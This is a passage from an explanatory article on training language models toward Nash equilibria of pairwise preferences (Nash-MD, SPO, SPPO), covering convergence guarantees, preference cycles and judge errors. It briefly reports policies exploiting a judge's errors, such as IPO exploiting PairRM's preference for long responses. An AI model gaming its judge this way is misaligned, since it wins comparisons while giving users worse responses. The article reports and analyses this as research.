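| Nash-MD, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% |

The policy trained against the reference policy did worst, and Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have overfitted to this opponent. But the self-play policy did better against the same opponent, even on the penalized objective that the first policy was trained to maximize (98.1% versus 93.3%). Saturation seems a better explanation, since the policy trained against the reference policy nearly always beats it.

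The best Nash-MD policy beat all 13 other policies in the comparison. Munos and colleagues caution that the comparison with the Bradley–Terry baseline isn't like for like, because the two methods used different judges. They also didn't tune the settings of each method separately.

### SPO and the round-robin

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer can look for the equilibrium by training one policy against its own samples, instead of the usual two policies against each other. Two policies that start out identical and follow the same update rule stay identical, so the second is unnecessary.

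Their method, SPO, samples several responses, compares every pair and rewards each response by its win rate:

r(y) = average of P(y ≻ y′) over responses y′ from the current policy

A round-robin within a GRPO group estimates the same quantity by comparing each rollout with the other n − 1. Swamy and colleagues use a scale from −1 to 1, but GRPO's normalization removes the difference. A developer who rewards rollouts by their round-robin win rate is therefore using SPO's reward, even if they aren't seeking an equilibrium.

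The resulting updates can still differ, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a policy has reached the equal mixture and a group of eight contains three copies of A, three of B and two of C. Counting each rollout's tie with itself, the win rates are 0.525 for A, 0.475 for B and 0.5 for C. These differences come only from random sampling, and without the division they would change the policy very little. GRPO turns them into advantages of 1.15, −1.15 and 0.

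Converting win probabilities into outright wins can also change the equilibrium. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.9, while B beats C and C beats A with probability 0.6 each. The equilibrium policy then produces A and B with probability 1/6 each, and C with probability 2/3. If the judge outputs only the likelier winner of each pair, all three wins count equally and the equilibrium policy produces each response with probability 1/3. Sampling verdicts according to the win probabilities avoids this, but rewards based on ranks or knockout tournaments don't, because they aren't average win probabilities.

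Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not language models. To reduce the number of comparisons, they compared each new sample with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones. This queue doesn't carry over to language models, because the responses being compared must answer the same prompt.

### SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, brought the idea to language models with a method called SPPO. It replaces reinforcement learning with a squared loss on sampled responses:

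loss = [ log( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ) − η · ( P(y ≻ π_old | x) − ½ ) ]²

The loss is lowest when a response's probability rises if it wins more than half its comparisons, falls if it wins fewer than half, and stays the same if it wins exactly half.

In each round, the policy writes five responses per prompt and PairRM, the small pairwise model described earlier, compares them. Training uses only the best and the worst. Starting from Mistral 7B, the SPPO researchers ran three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each, and did the same with DPO and with IPO, a related method that fits the difference between two responses. These are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length:

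| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |

The model started at 17.1%. SPPO was the only method that kept improving, but its lead depends partly on who implements the baseline. A DPO model from the company Snorkel, with the same starting model and judge, reached 26.4%.

*RSPO* (2025) points out that SPPO's policy can drift far from its starting point over several rounds. A model as small as PairRM may judge unfamiliar responses badly, so the policy can learn to exploit its errors. *RSPO* therefore adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, as Nash-MD does. *S-SPPO* (2026) also modifies SPPO's objective, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game with a KL penalty to image-generating diffusion models.

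### Whether training settles or circles

Self-play without a penalty doesn't settle in the 0.7 cycle. If the policy writes A too often, C wins most often and becomes more common. That favors B, and B's rise favors A again. The policy circles the equal mixture, and because each update is a finite step, it moves slightly farther from that mixture each time.

Nash-MD's blending step pulls the policy back toward the reference policy. The table shows what happens close to the equal mixture with η = 1, if the reference policy is itself the equal mixture. One circle takes about 55 updates:

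| Update | Change in distance from the equilibrium after one circle |
|---|---|
| Self-play without a penalty | 44% further away |
| Nash-MD, τ = 0.008 | 7% closer |
| Nash-MD, τ = 0.05 | 91% closer |

A larger τ makes training settle faster, but when the reference policy isn't an equal mixture, it also moves the equilibrium toward that policy.

The guarantees for SPO and SPPO apply only to the average of all the policies produced during training, which approaches the equilibrium. To use that average, a developer would have to keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each request. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) points out that this would take a lot of storage and computation. In practice, SPO returns the policy that does best on validation data, and the SPPO results come from the latest policy, so the guarantees don't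 cover either one.

Nash-MD's guarantee does cover the last policy. After T updates with a suitable step size,

KL( π*, π_T ) ≤ 8 / ( τ² · (T + 1) )

Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 and 10,000 training steps, which gives a bound of 12.5. This bound is weak because it allows the policy's probabilities for the equilibrium's responses to be, on a geometric average, about 270,000 times too low. The theorem also assumes exact updates to every response's probability, while the experiments used sampled gradients.

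Later work has mainly tried to improve these guarantees. *Unregularized Linear Convergence* proves that the last policy can converge quickly without a KL penalty if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. That condition fails whenever one response loses to all the others, because no equilibrium includes it. Since a language model can produce gibberish, the condition seems unlikely to hold in practice.

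Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that a policy that only compares responses it already tends to write may rarely produce the ones it needs to learn about. They prove that the resulting losses during training can grow exponentially with 1/τ (125 at the setting Munos and colleagues used), and their method removes this exponential growth by adding deliberate exploration.

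It is also hard to check whether a language model has reached an equilibrium. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses the duality gap, which measures how much a player could still gain by switching strategies and is zero only at an equilibrium. Computing it for a language model would mean training another policy to find the best opponent. Researchers therefore usually report win rates against a few chosen opponents, but a stronger opponent could still exist.

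### Whether a mixed policy is wanted

The best argument for a mixture is that it can treat people who disagree more equally. In the Condorcet example, a policy that always writes A gives the first reader their favorite response and the second reader their least favorite. An equal mixture gives each reader their first, second and third choice equally often.

Munos and colleagues add that the equilibrium changes smoothly with the population. In their example, three types of people are almost equally common and their combined preferences form a cycle. A tiny shift in the mix of people changes which response has the highest Bradley–Terry score, so a policy that maximizes the score switches entirely to another response, while the equilibrium's probabilities barely change.

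This comparison leaves out the KL penalty that ordinary RLHF uses. With the penalty, nearly equal scores keep the policy close to the reference policy, so it doesn't suddenly switch to one response. In the 0.7 cycle, where Bradley–Terry gives all three responses the same score, the policy keeps the reference policy's proportions. If those proportions are equal, RLHF and the Nash objective produce the same policy.

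Randomness may not benefit a single user. Someone who asks the same medical question twice shouldn't get different advice because the pooled preferences of strangers contain a cycle. If users differ in whether they want accuracy, clarity or brevity, the developer could let them say which they want, and might then find one response that clearly suits each user.

Treating preference learning as a game is also open to question. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that it isn't inherently a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The opponent in the Nash objective is a mathematical device, since users don't normally receive responses from a rival policy designed to beat the one they are using. Protection against that rival matters only if it also improves responses for users.

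### If the cycles are judge errors

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, but the judge wrongly ranks C above A, so its verdicts form a symmetric cycle. At equilibrium, the policy then produces C, the worst response, a third of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fit to the same verdicts would give all three responses equal scores. Training on those scores with the KL penalty would keep the three responses in the reference policy's proportions, so it would also fail to find A but wouldn't push the policy toward C.

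An error in the judge's comparison of two responses can also change the share of a third. In the example where A beats B with probability 0.9 and the other two probabilities are 0.6, suppose the true probability for A over B is also 0.6. The equilibrium should then be an equal mixture, but the judge's error doubles C's share from one third to two thirds, even though the judge was right about both comparisons that involved C.

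Many cycles occur among responses of nearly equal quality, so mixing them does little harm. Random errors also tend to cancel when the developer averages enough verdicts. But SPO doesn't train a reward model that could average out the noise. When Swamy and colleagues flipped some preferences at random, SPO did about as well as a learned reward model on some control tasks and noticeably worse on others.

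A fixed bias is more dangerous because collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it. With PairRM as the judge, the final IPO policy beat the final SPPO policy, although SPPO did much better on AlpacaEval. In the SPPO paper, Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's preference for long responses, which IPO exploited. A policy can therefore win more of the judge's comparisons while producing worse responses.

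### Whether the gains come from cycles or fresh data

Self-play changes two things at once. It can handle cycles, and it keeps comparing responses that the current policy actually writes. A result in the appendix of Munos and colleagues helps separate these effects. If a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to unlimited comparisons between pairs of the policy's own responses, then for every response

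average Bradley–Terry win probability against the policy = true win rate against the policy

This holds even if the preferences are cyclic and the model gets individual pairs wrong. The left-hand side rises with the response's score, so the scores rank responses in the same order as SPO's reward does.

Suppose a policy writes A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. In the 0.7 cycle, the true win rates against this policy are 0.50 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.64 for C. A Bradley–Terry model refitted to the policy's responses would rank C first, as SPO does. As the policy changes, another refit would change the ranking again.

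In the typo example, SPO initially favors B if all three responses are equally common, because B easily beats its flawed copy. Once the copy makes up less than one-ninth of responses, A has the higher win rate, so SPO favors A. A refitted Bradley–Terry model would also switch to A, while a fixed one would keep favoring B.

Swamy and colleagues recognize that frequently updated reward models might find the equilibrium on average. But in their experiments with artificial cycles, the reward model typically drove the policy to a single option even though they kept retraining it, while SPO came very close to the right mixture. The difference may be because the reward model learned from stored samples that included older behavior. On ordinary control tasks, freezing the reward model partway through training consistently lowered performance, which is more direct evidence that fresh data matters.

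In the language-model experiments, SPPO did better than DPO and IPO. Fresh responses can't explain its lead, since all three methods trained on them with the same judge. Handling preference cycles doesn't explain it well either, because iterated IPO is designed to reach the same equilibrium and did worst. The form of the loss is a likelier cause, since SPPO gives each response its own target while DPO and IPO constrain only the difference between two responses.

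An ablation also supports this. When the researchers estimated the win rates for SPPO's loss from only the best and worst responses, instead of all five, the final win rate on AlpacaEval was 28.3%, compared with 28.5%. A single pair can't contain a cycle, so SPPO kept almost all of its gain without the comparisons that could have revealed one.

The name *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) can also be misleading. The method is designed to find a Nash equilibrium, but according to Wu and colleagues, its practical version repeatedly applies the ordinary DPO loss, which assumes the Bradley–Terry model.

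There is better evidence that equilibria help when cycles are known to exist, but it comes from evaluation rather than training. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) pools the preferences of simulated voters and compares an equilibrium-based ranking method with several alternatives, including Bradley–Terry. The equilibrium method did best with three or more voters, whose pooled preferences can form cycles. However, one of the main measures was exploitability, or how much an opponent could gain, which favors a method designed to find an equilibrium.

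A developer could isolate the effect of cycles in training by collecting new comparisons every round and refitting a Bradley–Terry model and a pairwise model on the same data. Any advantage the pairwise model gains from handling cycles should be largest on prompts where repeated human judgments confirm a cycle, and should mostly disappear on the rest.
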